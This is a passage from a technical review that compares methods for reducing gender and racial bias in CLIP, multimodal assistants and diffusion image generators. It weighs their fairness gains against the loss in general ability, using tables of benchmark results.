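3. Project those latents' directions out of the suspicious images, leaving the other images alone.

DIAL+ does not require the attributes to be named. It switches off one latent at a time and records whether an image's predicted class changes. The latents that most often change the prediction among the suspicious images become the directions to remove.

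The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, COVID-19 contains chest X-rays, and FMOW contains satellite images.

| Test | Unedited | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9 | 83.5 | 83.4 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4 | 52.8 | 42.3 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| ISIC | 42.2 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
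| COVID-19 | 44.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| FMOW | 18.1 | 19.9 | 19.2 |

DIAL+ never makes the worst group worse in these tests, and it often does nearly as well as DIAL. But its gain on Waterbirds is 37 points with one version of CLIP and less than one point with another. The COVID-19 gain is very uncertain because the percentages are consistent with a group of only 29 or 58 images, so the improvement may come from one or two X-rays.

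DIAL also makes image searches fairer. On FairFace, it lowered gender MaxSkew from 0.30 to 0.11 and ethnicity MaxSkew from 0.61 to 0.32. DIAL+ can't be used for searches in the same way, because it identifies latents by their effect on the predicted class, and a search has no classes.

Alavi's MD-PEEL is a training counterpart that starts from a network's mistakes. It compares captions of images the network finds difficult with captions of those it classifies most confidently, and a language model suggests a cue that might explain the difference. MD-PEEL then edits that cue in photographs, checks whether the network's output changes, and retrains the network on edited images if it does. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, MD-PEEL beat methods that use group labels when it was given exact edits. When it had to generate the edits itself, it did worse than with exact edits but still improved on ordinary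 training in five of six benchmarks.

None of these methods can guarantee finding every bias, because data alone don't determine which cues are legitimate. If every nurse in the training photographs is a woman in scrubs, the photographs don't show whether a model should rely on the scrubs or on gender. Alavi gives a general version of this argument, in which two causal explanations fit the same data but imply that different cues will stay reliable.

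Each method relies on an assumption. DIAL+, for example, assumes that a latent is unwanted if it often determines the class of images that look out of place, but a latent for a bird's beak could do that too.

For a known list of edits, Alavi's certificate gives a narrower guarantee, an upper limit on a model's error rate on any mixture of original and edited images. Suppose the model is wrong on 8% of the original images, its answer changes on 3% of the edited ones, and an audit shows that at most 5% of the edits damaged the content that matters. The limit is then 8 + 3/0.95, or about 11.2%, plus a margin for sampling error. The certificate assumes that the images with acceptable edits are typical of the whole population. It doesn't cover cues outside the list or several edits applied to the same image.

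### New kinds of image

Many debiasing methods learn from collections of faces, but users also search photographs of whole people in busy scenes. Lian and colleagues conclude that methods fitted to face datasets perform poorly on such photographs. Their results support this only in part:

| Method | CelebA gap | FACET gap | Flickr30K skew | COCO skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 45.0 | 49.8 | 20.3 | 13.4 |
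| SFID | 41.6 | 49.8 | 13.6 | 13.2 |
| FairerCLIP | 41.4 | 50.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Plain projection | 42.1 | 50.2 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Lian and colleagues | 40.1 | 47.5 | 11.8 | 10.1 |

The first two columns show the widest gap in true positive rates for any class, in percentage points. The last two show MaxSkew multiplied by 100. SFID overwrites the numbers that best predict an attribute, and FairerCLIP is Dehdashtian and colleagues' method for reducing statistical dependence. Both learn from labelled faces.

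These two methods narrow the gap on CelebA, which consists of faces, but not on FACET, which shows whole people at work. However, they greatly reduce gender skew on Flickr30K, a collection of everyday scenes, and FairerCLIP also does well on COCO. Plain projection, which uses no photographs, doesn't narrow the gap on FACET either. FACET may therefore be difficult more because it covers many occupations than because the two methods were trained on faces.

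Results can change even between two collections of faces. SEM-bi and PRISM both lowered MaxSkew on FairFace for race and gender with two versions of CLIP. Guimard and colleagues ran the same stereotype queries on UTKFace:

| Model and attribute | Unedited CLIP | SEM-bi | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, race | 0.475 | 0.498 | 0.508 |
| ViT-B/16, gender | 0.321 | 0.319 | 0.293 |
| ViT-L/14, race | 0.461 | 0.419 | 0.543 |
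| ViT-L/14, gender | 0.185 | 0.217 | 0.198 |

SEM-bi made two of the four results worse, and PRISM made three worse. SEM-bi changes only the query's embedding, so it made the same edit on both datasets, and whether that edit made the search fairer depended on the photographs.

DeBiasLens transferred better. An and colleagues tested it on PATA and PAIRS, two image sets they had not used to train the autoencoder or pick latents. Average gender MaxSkew fell from 18.2 to 12.1, compared with 14.5 for the learned prompt. MaxSkew fell in seven of the eight combinations of image set and query type, but rose from 10.2 to 11.9 for activities on PATA. An and colleagues conclude that the latents represent a "universal demographic concept". The results show that the method isn't limited to FairFace, but two more image sets can't establish that it works everywhere.

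An and colleagues also tested DeBiasLens in the assistant InternVL2-8B, using different data to train the autoencoder and pick latents. The unedited model correctly answered 83.8% of questions about gender that a picture can't settle. Accuracy was 84.3% when both steps used synthetic pictures made from the same benchmark as the questions, 86.3% when the autoencoder was trained on FairFace and the latents were picked with the synthetic pictures, and 86.7% when both steps used FairFace.

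The choice of training data therefore mattered more than the choice of labelled examples, and training on pictures more like the test images did not give better results. A likely reason is that the synthetic set was small, with only 206 pictures for gender. A developer with only a few images from a new setting may do better to keep an autoencoder trained on a larger dataset and use the new images only to pick latents.

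### When the model changes

An autoencoder works only with the embeddings of the model it was trained on. Bărbălau and colleagues list having to train a new one for each model as a limitation of their method. Yalavarthi and colleagues reused their autoencoders across datasets but trained a separate one for each version of CLIP.

Fine-tuning a model can make an autoencoder trained on the earlier version useless. CLIP lost most of its features in the ordinary fine-tuning that Morelli and colleagues tested. An edit that uses the old autoencoder would still run without an error, but the latent once labelled "male" might no longer represent men.

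Fine-tuning can also make projection less effective. If it turns the gender direction by an angle θ, removing the old direction leaves a fraction sin θ of the gender component's length. This is 17% for a turn of 10 degrees and 50% for a turn of 30 degrees. To update plain projection, a developer only needs to embed the prompts again, while DeBiasLens may need a new autoencoder and a new selection of latents.

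If a developer fine-tunes only an assistant's language model, the assistant's image embeddings stay the same, and the edit affects them as before. But the language model may learn to use the gender information that remains after the edit differently. Batra and colleagues saw a similar change in spatial reasoning, which depended more on the same features after the last stage of training.

Debiasing by training leaves no separate edit that can go out of date, but later training can change the same weights again. Ordinary fine-tuning includes no fairness objective, so it may not preserve the earlier debiasing. Fine-tuning on the eye scans of Luo and colleagues narrowed some gaps between groups and widened others, although that model had not been debiased first.

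There is little direct evidence about which approach survives fine-tuning better. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), it is unclear how to reduce shortcuts effectively when one developer trains a general model and another fine-tunes it for a specific task. A useful experiment would debias one copy of a model by editing features and another by retraining, fine-tune both on the same ordinary data, and then measure skew and worst-group accuracy again. It should test the feature edit both unchanged and refitted to the new embeddings, since a developer could refit it in practice.

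## How much general ability does each approach cost?

Debiasing can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to a protected attribute, such as recognizing a church or reading a chart. Researchers measure this loss by running the same standard tests before and after debiasing.

### Turning up a feature edit

An and colleagues raised DeBiasLens's mixing weight step by step in CLIP ViT-B/16 and measured accuracy on ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten classes that are easy to tell apart. The table shows the accuracy in percent and gender MaxSkew multiplied by 100.

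| Mixing weight | Image encoder: accuracy | Image encoder: skew | Text encoder: accuracy | Text encoder: skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5 | 18.8 | 99.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.4 | 99.0 | 16.2 | 99.1 | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | 97.5 | 14.2 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 88.6 | 11.7 | 96.3 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 59.1 | 10.6 | 87.8 | 13.2 |

At the recommended weight of 0.6, the image encoder loses two points of accuracy, which raises its error rate fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.5%. A test with classes that are more alike would probably show a larger loss, because a smaller shift in the embedding could change the answer. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 1 lowers accuracy by another 38.4 points and skew by only another 3.6.

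In the text encoder, weights above 0.6 make both accuracy and skew worse, so there is no reason to use them.

An and colleagues also tested two assistants. MME has a perception part, with tasks such as counting objects, and a smaller reasoning part. MMMU contains college-level questions, and SEED-Bench-2 covers a broad range of image tasks.

| Assistant and mixing weight | MME perception | MME reasoning | MMMU | SEED-Bench-2 |
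|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0 | 1,205 | 235 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.6 | 1,188 | 266 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 1 | 931 | 222 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| InternVL2-8B, 0 | 1,647 | 537 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| InternVL2-8B, 0.6 | 1,617 | 478 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| InternVL2-8B, 1 | 1,562 | 401 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| InternVL2-8B, latents pushed negative, 0.6 | 524 | 224 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

With the edit at a weight of 0.6, LLaVA's total MME score is 1% higher than without it, and at full weight it is 20% lower. InternVL2's losses are mostly in reasoning, where its score falls by 11% at 0.6 and 25% at full weight, while its SEED-Bench-2 score falls by only 1% and 4%. The changes in its MMMU score are probably noise, because the development set has 150 questions and a drop from 0.43 to 0.39 is about six answers.

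The last row comes from a stronger edit, in which An and colleagues set the gender latents to negative values instead of zero. InternVL2's scores collapsed to the same values at every mixing weight from 0.2 to 0.8. MME pairs each question whose answer is yes with one whose answer is no, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 500 for perception and 200 for reasoning. InternVL2 was probably doing little more than repeating one answer.

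These results don't fit the abstract of the DeBiasLens paper, which describes reducing models' bias "without degrading their semantic knowledge". Later in the paper, An and colleagues report a "comparatively minimal drop of 4-10 in average general performance" for InternVL2. That is closer to the data, in which its total MME score falls by 4.1% at a weight of 0.6 and by 10.1% at full weight.

### Does rebuilding cause the loss, or the edit?

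DeBiasLens's cost may come from the autoencoder's rebuilding error, which a developer could avoid, or from the latents it switches off.

Rebuilding CLIP's image representations with an autoencoder loses a good deal of information, even before any feature is edited. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that, on ImageNet photographs, the rebuilt representations failed to reproduce 9.9% of the variation in the originals for ViT-B/16, 17.6% for ViT-L/14 and 11.5% for the higher-resolution ViT-L/14. DeBiasLens's autoencoder was trained on cropped faces, so it may lose more than this on images of other things, such as churches and garbage trucks. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), replacing CLIP's final image representation with its rebuilt version usually lowered zero-shot accuracy, even with no other change.

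The matching test for DeBiasLens would run ImageNette with the autoencoder attached and every latent left on. The published tables don't include this test, but a comparison on InternVL2 comes close. At full mixing weight, switching off the top latent for each gender lowered the total MME score by 221 points, and switching off every gender latent that passed the selection rule lowered it by only 32 more. The difference would probably be bigger if the missing latents caused most of the damage, so the autoencoder's reconstruction is the likelier cause.

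An edit can also do great damage without any rebuilding, as in the subtraction baseline of Bărbălau and colleagues. They measured how well a classifier could still recognize hair colour on CelebA, using the AUC in the worst group, where guessing scores 50%. The table shows this AUC and the KL divergence for gender in search results, where lower is fairer. The 16 latents in every row were chosen by the same rule.

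| What the edit removes | KL divergence | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.114 | 75.5% |
| The 16 latents' contributions | 0.061 | 52.8% |
| All 16 encoder directions | 0.035 | 62.9% |
| One direction combined from the 16 (S&P TopK) | 0.079 | 75.2% |

Subtracting the contributions leaves the classifier barely better than guessing, and the edit causes the whole loss. When the researchers instead picked latents that tracked an image's similarity to gender prompts, the same subtraction lowered AUC by less than a point, but the KL divergence fell only to 0.101.

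Combining the 16 directions into one, which Bărbălau and colleagues call interpolation, restores almost all the lost ability. They write that it "fully preserves" accuracy on the task, and accuracy does stay within 0.3 points. But it also loses more than half of the gain in fairness. Removing all 16 directions lowers the KL divergence by 0.079, compared with 0.035 for removing the combined direction.

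### The same edit in different assistants

*GGSS* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted several existing feature-level methods to four open assistants: Pixtral-12B, Qwen3-VL-4B and two 7B versions of LLaVA-1.6. It applied every edit at the point where image information enters the language model, and measured general ability with MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions.

The GGSS method compares photographs that differ only in a person's apparent race or gender to find the directions in which the model's internal vectors differ. The model represents an image as many vectors, one for each small region. GGSS rotates these vectors away from the race or gender directions without changing their length, and it rotates those that carry more demographic information further. Background regions therefore change less than faces.

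GGSS reduced average bias by 55% to 90%, depending on the model, and changed MMStar accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The results for other methods varied widely between models. One adaptation of BendVLM, tuned to reduce racial bias, lowered Pixtral's accuracy from 53.6% to 6.9% and that of one LLaVA model from 37.3% to 2.9%. These scores are far below chance, which suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers. The same method lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 2.5 points and slightly raised the other LLaVA model's.

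Preserving the vectors' length seems to matter most for Pixtral. Removing the race directions by ordinary projection lowered its score by 6.3 points, while a version that preserved length lowered it by 0.1. Sun and colleagues conclude that preserving length becomes more important as models grow. They may be right, but Pixtral is the only model in the study with more than seven billion parameters, so something other than its size could explain the result.

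At the settings that minimized bias, GGSS made the assistants much worse at reporting the targeted attribute from close-up photographs of faces, a loss that MMStar does not measure. This matters if a blind user asks for a description. A weaker edit avoids most of this loss. On Qwen3-VL, an edit at half strength kept race recognition within four points of the original and still achieved 55% of the reduction in one measure of racial bias.

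### What retraining an assistant costs

Girrbach and colleagues compared several ways of debiasing assistants in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*. They chose five of the 22 assistants they had tested for bias: LLaVA-1.5-13B, two 7B versions of LLaVA-1.6, MobileVLM-7B and InternVL2-8B. They used half of the traits, skills and occupations for training and the other half to measure the result. Apart from prompt engineering, every method used the loss

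|p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|

where p is the probability of each answer to a question that the photograph can't settle. The methods differ in what they change:

- Full fine-tuning changes all the weights in the language model's layers.
- LoRA trains added matrices with a rank of 128.
- Prompt tuning learns 20 vectors and inserts them at the start of every prompt.
- Pruning deletes parts of the language model that matter for this loss but little for the MME score.
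- Prompt engineering adds an instruction not to judge people by characteristics such as gender.

The loss has no term for gender and none that rewards the model for keeping its other abilities. It is lowest when the model splits its probability evenly between "yes" and "no", which leaves none for "unsure", the most sensible answer. In practice, the probability of "unsure" rose too. Girrbach and colleagues think this happened because they shuffled the order of the options, so the models learned to spread their probability over all three option letters.

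The table gives averages over the five assistants. The bias columns show the share of items with a significant difference between photographs of women and men. The other columns show the relative change in scores on four tests of general ability.

| Method | Bias: traits | Bias: skills | Bias: occupations | MMBench | MME | MMMU | SEED-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.56 | – | – | – | – |
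| Prompt engineering | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −10.9% | −2.5% | −11.5% | −4.1% |
| Prompt tuning | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.15 | −59.2% | −57.0% | −2.1% | −22.4% |
| Pruning 10% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.33 | −35.4% | −16.9% | −31.8% | −19.4% |
| Pruning 50% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.31 | −91.9% | −51.3% | −58.3% | −73.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.29 | −24.0% | −17.1% | +22.9% | −14.0% |
| LoRA | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.38 | −9.6% | −13.6% | +1.6% | −4.8% |

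Prompt tuning removes the most bias but ruins the models' general ability. Its MME score of 762 is close to that of a model that always gives the same answer, which would also show no gender bias. Pruning is worse than full fine-tuning in nearly every column. LoRA keeps more ability than full fine-tuning on three of the four tests but leaves more bias. I would ignore the apparent 22.9% gain on MMMU, because it is a rise from 0.26 to 0.31 on a small test where guessing would score about 0.25.

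Girrbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning offers the best trade-off, with LoRA as the cautious option. But results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Fine-tuning worked best on InternVL2-8B, the most capable and most biased of the five. It halved the bias on traits and almost eliminated it on skills and occupations, a larger reduction than the 40 to 50% that An and colleagues report for DeBiasLens on the same model. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased of the five, both LoRA and full fine-tuning increased bias, with full fine-tuning increasing it more.

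Training doesn't always reduce general ability this much. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) examined language models that generate text by gradually filling in masked words. Fine-tuning one model, LLaDA, to reduce bias caused no significant loss in general knowledge or in following instructions. For two other models, at least one training strategy caused no significant loss on any of the tests. These models handle only text, but the results suggest that the loss function used by Girrbach and colleagues, rather than training itself, may explain part of the damage.

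A debiasing method can also look better than it is when it is compared with poorly tuned ordinary training. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared 12 methods for training image classifiers on seven datasets. Most did not clearly beat ordinary training once its settings, especially the optimizer and learning rate, had been carefully tuned. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, often improved both fairness and accuracy.

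### What one combined score hides

An and colleagues combine bias and ability into a single trade-off score, where higher is better:

| Method | Trade-off score |
|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 0.92 |
| Pruning 50% | 1.18 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.29 |
| LoRA | 1.30 |
| Prompt engineering | 1.35 |
| Pruning 5% | 1.53 |
| DeBiasLens, weight 0.6 | 1.54 |
| DeBiasLens, weight 1 | 1.60 |

The score is described only as "proportional to" the change in bias minus the change in performance, and no scale is given for either. DeBiasLens scores highest, but at its recommended weight it beats light pruning by only 0.01. The score is also higher at full mixing weight than at 0.6, although An and colleagues chose 0.6 to preserve ability. A polite instruction in the prompt scores higher than LoRA, even though LoRA removed far more bias in tests by Girrbach and colleagues.

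The ranking of methods can depend entirely on how much weight ability gets. One way to score the methods in Girrbach and colleagues' results is to subtract the average percentage loss in ability from the percentage reduction in bias. Prompt tuning then comes first with 48, just ahead of full fine-tuning with 47 and LoRA with 32, even though the models lost more than half of their MME score with prompt tuning. If the loss in ability counts double, prompt tuning drops to 13 and full fine-tuning leads with 39. Also leaving out the unreliable MMMU results puts LoRA first.

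A combined score can also hide which groups lose accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of men and 80% of women. One debiased version is right for 91% of men and 83% of women, which narrows the gap by two points and raises average accuracy by two. Another is right for 79% of each group, which narrows the gap by ten points and lowers average accuracy by six. Adding the two changes gives both versions a score of 4, although the first improves accuracy for both groups and the second reduces it for both.

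Tan and colleagues compare each group's accuracy with its accuracy under a well-tuned ordinary model. They first look for versions that do better for both groups. If there are none, they consider versions that help the disadvantaged group but harm the other. They treat versions that harm both groups as undesirable, even if the accuracy gap between the groups is small.

### A proved limit on the change

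All the losses in general ability above were measured, but Lian and colleagues prove a limit on how far their edit can move an embedding. They scale every embedding to length 1 and split it into two perpendicular parts. The attribute part, of length a, lies along the differences between prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". The neutral part, of length n, is everything else, and a² + n² = 1.

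The edit shortens the attribute part to a length k and stretches the neutral part until the total length is 1 again. The cosine similarity between the edited and original embeddings is then

ka + n√(1 − k²)

If k equals a, the embedding is unchanged and the similarity is 1. If k is 0, the attribute part is fully removed and the similarity is n. Any value in between keeps the embedding closer to the original than full removal does.

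Lian and colleagues look for a compromise that holds up whether a user cares more about fairness or about similarity. Their solution is

k = (E − n√(E² − a²)) / (E² + n²), where E = a + (1 − n)/a

Suppose the attribute part has length 0.6 and the neutral part 0.8. Then E is about 0.93 and k is about 0.24. The similarity to the original falls from 1 to 0.92, whereas full removal would lower it to 0.80.

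Both costs are then about 40% of their maximums (0.24 of 0.6 and 0.08 of 0.20). The optimization problem in the paper compares the two costs without scaling them, which would give a k of about 0.13, so the formula seems to be the solution to a version that first divides each cost by its maximum. The limit holds either way, because both values of k lie between 0 and a.

The edit leaves some of the attribute in place by design. With two groups, there is a single attribute direction, and the edit keeps each embedding on the same side of it. A classifier that uses only that side would therefore be as accurate as before.

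Even a small change in similarity can reduce accuracy on a task. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.25 to "nurse" and 0.24 to "doctor". A change of 0.02 in either could reverse the classification, even if the edited embeddings are still very close to the originals.

Lian and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the similarity between an image and a text can change when the edit applies to both. If the image embedding's similarity to its original falls by d₁ and the text embedding's by d₂, the limit is

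√(2d₁) + √(2d₂)

If each falls by 0.08, the limit is 0.80. CLIP's similarity for a matching image and caption is usually only about 0.2 to 0.3, so the limit rules out almost nothing. Even if the attribute part of each embedding had a length of 0.1, the limit would be 0.12, about half of a typical similarity.

One trained method also has a theorem about general ability. In *DSO*, Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to find small adjustments to an assistant's neurons that make stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers equally common. Training must keep the KL divergence between the adjusted and original models' answers below a set limit. The researchers prove that this limit protects the model's other capabilities, assuming that extreme values of a relevant quantity are rare. Users can also weaken the adjustment after training. However, training enforces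 the limit on questions about people and occupations, so the model could still change more on other tasks.

### What the edit costs in image search

To measure the practical loss in performance, Lian and colleagues tested their edit on image search with CLIP ViT-L/14, using recall over the top five results. They compared it with other methods, including CLIP-clip, which uses labels to find the numbers in an embedding that carry the most information about gender and deletes them.

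| Method | Trained? | COCO recall | COCO skew | Flickr30K recall | Flickr30K skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | – | 83.8 | 13.4 | 91.0 | 20.3 |
| SFID | Yes | 77.4 | 13.2 | 86.8 | 13.6 |
| Learned prompt | Yes | 77.2 | 12.8 | 87.2 | 12.9 |
| FairerCLIP | Yes | 76.8 | 10.2 | 87.9 | 12.2 |
| CLIP-clip | No | 76.1 | 9.9 | 87.7 | 11.7 |
| Plain projection | No | 74.5 | 13.6 | 84.4 | 14.1 |
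| Calibrated projection | No | 75.2 | 13.8 | 85.3 | 14.3 |
| Lian and colleagues | No | 81.1 | 10.1 | 90.4 | 11.8 |

The edit by Lian and colleagues lowers recall by 2.7 points on COCO and 0.6 on Flickr30K. The three trained methods lower it by 6.4 to 7.0 points on COCO and 3.1 to 4.2 on Flickr30K. CLIP-clip has slightly lower skew than the edit, but the difference is within the margin of error and its recall is much worse.

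Plain projection requires no training but has the lowest recall in the table, so avoiding training isn't enough to preserve general ability. The edit by Lian and colleagues has better recall. Unlike plain projection, it spares what the male and female prompts have in common, keeps part of the attribute, and changes images as well as text. Their main ablation tests vary the prompts and the encoder but not how much of the attribute the edit keeps, so we can't tell from them how much the proved compromise contributes to the better recall.

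The pattern is similar in classification. On FACET's occupations, the edit lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.1 points, while the other methods lowered it by 1.0 to 2.2. For hair colour on CelebA, the edit raised the score from 54.0 to 56.5, and every other method lowered it. The three trained methods in the search test had learned from faces, so training on more varied photographs might narrow the difference in that test.

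## Do the answers change for models that generate images?

A search engine ranks existing photographs, but an image generator invents a person each time someone asks for "a doctor". That person will usually look like a man or a woman, so no single picture can be balanced. Fairness can only be judged across many pictures made from the same prompt, and a fair generator shows different groups in whatever proportions someone has chosen. If the prompt asks for "a male doctor", though, every picture should show a man.

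Erasing gender from the prompt's representation achieves neither aim. A prompt has the same text embedding every time, so its pictures differ only because each one starts from different random noise. Editing the embedding changes how often the pictures show a man, but making it equally similar to "man" and "woman" doesn't make pictures of men and women equally likely.

### From noise to a picture

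Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, two families of open generators, are diffusion models. They turn random noise into a picture over a few dozen steps, guided by the embedding of the prompt. To train the newer versions, developers mix real pictures with noise:

x = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

The network learns to predict the velocity v, which is the noise minus the picture, from the mixture x, the time t and the text embedding c. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step of size Δt:

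new x = x − Δt × v(x, t, c)

Suppose one number in the picture should be 0.2 and the noise is 1.0. Halfway through, x is 0.6 and the correct velocity is 0.8. A step of 0.1 gives 0.52, which is the right mixture for t = 0.4. Older versions predict the noise instead of the velocity, using a similar loop. Most of these models work on a compressed picture, which a decoder expands at the end.

The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) lists four places where a debiasing method can act: the prompt, the text embedding, the weights and the denoising steps. Methods that act inside the network depend on its design. Older versions of Stable Diffusion use a U-Net, which narrows to a bottleneck in the middle. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 use diffusion transformers, which have no such bottleneck and process text and image together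 in every layer.

### Editing the prompt's representation

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, apply a sparse autoencoder to the text encoder. They train it on the encoder's internal vectors for 257,478 short biographies. For each of 28 professions, they subtract the average latents for women from those for men, which gives a difference d. At run time, they shift the vector z for the job word:

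z′ = z + W_dec(γd)

Here γ is a small negative number. For a profession outside the list, the method uses a weighted average of the 28 differences, giving the most weight to those for the most similar professions.

The method had little effect on neutral prompts. Wu and colleagues generated ten pictures for each of 83 professions and measured the share that showed whichever gender appeared more often for that profession. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this share fell from 85.2% to 83.5%, a change of 14 pictures out of 830. If a coin toss decided the gender in each picture, the share would average about 62%, so the edit removed only about 7% of the excess over chance. The paper's claim that the method "substantially reduces gender bias" doesn't fit this result.

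The formula may be part of the problem. Because d is always the male average minus the female average and γ is always negative, the edit pushes every profession towards women. That would presumably make the imbalance worse for nurses.

Image quality changed little on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, as measured by the Inception Score, which is higher when images are recognizable and varied. On Stable Diffusion XL, the score fell from 13.8 to 10.3.

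In the same study, removing the gender direction with calibrated projection apparently left Stable Diffusion 1.4 producing pictures of men almost every time. Of the pictures that should have shown a woman, 99.6% showed a man, and for neutral prompts the share of the more frequent gender rose to 99.8%. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same projection lowered the share for neutral prompts to 76.6%, the lowest of any method tested, but 15.4% of the pictures that should have shown women still showed the wrong gender.

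### Does the generator still obey?

Lian and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a harder test of whether pictures show the gender the prompt specifies. They picked the five gender-explicit prompts whose pictures matched the text worst according to CLIP, and three people checked 500 pictures for the wrong gender. The table also gives the average distance from an even gender split over 34 neutral prompts, multiplied by 100. The CLIP score in the table measures how well pictures match gender-explicit prompts.

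| Method | Bias on neutral prompts | Correct gender | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 47.9 | 75.4% | 32.8 |
| Plain projection | 39.6 | 53.4% | 19.7 |
| Calibrated projection | 41.5 | 56.6% | 20.7 |
| SFID | 41.1 | 67.2% | 22.6 |
| Lian and colleagues | 39.7 | 74.6% | 24.2 |

Plain projection lowers the rate at which the model follows prompts to near chance (50%). The edit by Lian and colleagues keeps that rate almost unchanged, probably because it retains part of the gender component instead of deleting all of it. These percentages are for the hardest prompts, so the model should follow ordinary prompts more often.

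The edit also lowers the model's CLIP score by about a quarter, so the pictures match their prompts less well in some way that counting wrong genders doesn't capture. It reduces bias on neutral prompts only modestly. The edited model's bias of 39.7 is what a 78/22 gender split in every occupation would produce, compared with 84/16 for the unedited model.

### Adjusting features inside the network

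*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffLens, which edits the U-Net's bottleneck. For each batch of pictures, DiffLens picks a group at random and strengthens that group's features rather than trying to erase gender. The variety therefore comes from the random choice.

The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on bottleneck vectors from 100,000 generated pictures, and a small classifier to predict the attribute from the same vectors. They then score each latent by its influence on the classifier:

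score of latent i = (sᵢ − sᵢ′) × (average slope of the prediction with respect to sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the latent's activity and sᵢ′ is a baseline, such as zero. The average runs along a straight path from the baseline to the actual activities. If a latent's activity is 3, its baseline is 0 and each unit raises the predicted probability of "male" by 0.1, its score is 0.3. DiffLens selects the 30 latents with the highest scores and multiplies their activity by a number set by hand, about 1.4 for gender and 5 for Black people. It adds only the resulting change to the original vector, so unlike DeBiasLens it introduces no rebuilding error.

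An ablation on a generator of celebrity faces supports choosing latents by their influence rather than their activity. Without edits, the distance from an even gender split was 0.226. Strengthening the most active latents raised it to 0.303, while strengthening the most influential ones lowered it to 0.002. Editing influential neurons without an autoencoder lowered it to 0.072 but made image quality clearly worse.

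The features can themselves be stereotypes. The gender features include short hair, moustaches and a sideways pose, which also affects age. A generator could therefore show equal numbers of men and women while making each group look more conventional.

### Training towards a chosen distribution

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) instead train the generator until its pictures match a distribution that the user specifies. The loss compares a whole batch with the target, because a single picture can't show whether the distribution is right.

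A classifier estimates the probability that each picture in a batch shows a man or a woman. The method draws one target label per picture from the chosen distribution and assigns the labels so that the total change to the pictures is as small as possible. It repeats the draw many times, averages the assignments, and gives each picture its most likely label. The loss is the classifier's cross-entropy for these labels, counting only pictures whose label is likely enough.

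Suppose four pictures have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% of showing a man, and the target is an even split. Four labels are drawn with even odds of "man" or "woman". The fourth picture looks most like a woman, so it gets the label "woman" if at least one of the four draws is "woman", which happens 94% of the time. The third gets it if at least two are, which happens 69% of the time. The second and first get it only 31% and 6% of the time. With a threshold of 80%, only the first and fourth pictures count, because each gets the same label in 94% of draws. Their losses are −ln 0.95, or 0.05, and −ln 0.40, or 0.92, so training mostly pushes the fourth picture towards a woman.

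Two further loss terms help preserve the images' content and quality. One penalizes differences from the image the original model would have generated from the same noise, with a lower weight on faces that need to change. The other keeps faces close to real ones. Training through every denoising step also required correcting the gradients, which otherwise grew so large that the loss didn't fall in 1,000 iterations.

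Shen and colleagues report that the debiasing also works on prompts with new styles and settings, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting". They also balanced gender and race while shifting the age split to 75% young and 25% old, and extended training to sports and personal descriptions by adding prompts for them. Training only five vectors placed before the prompt reduced gender bias considerably. Runway's *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* describes simpler training on synthetic pictures of people with varied skin tones and genders. It reports that a fairness measure improved by 150% for skin tone and 97.7% for gender.

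Shi and colleagues compared DiffLens with the fine-tuned model that Shen and colleagues released. They generated 500 pictures each of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists with Stable Diffusion. The first three columns show the distance from an even split. FID measures how far the pictures as a group are from real photographs of faces, and lower is better.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race | FID |
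|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 99 to 120 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161 |

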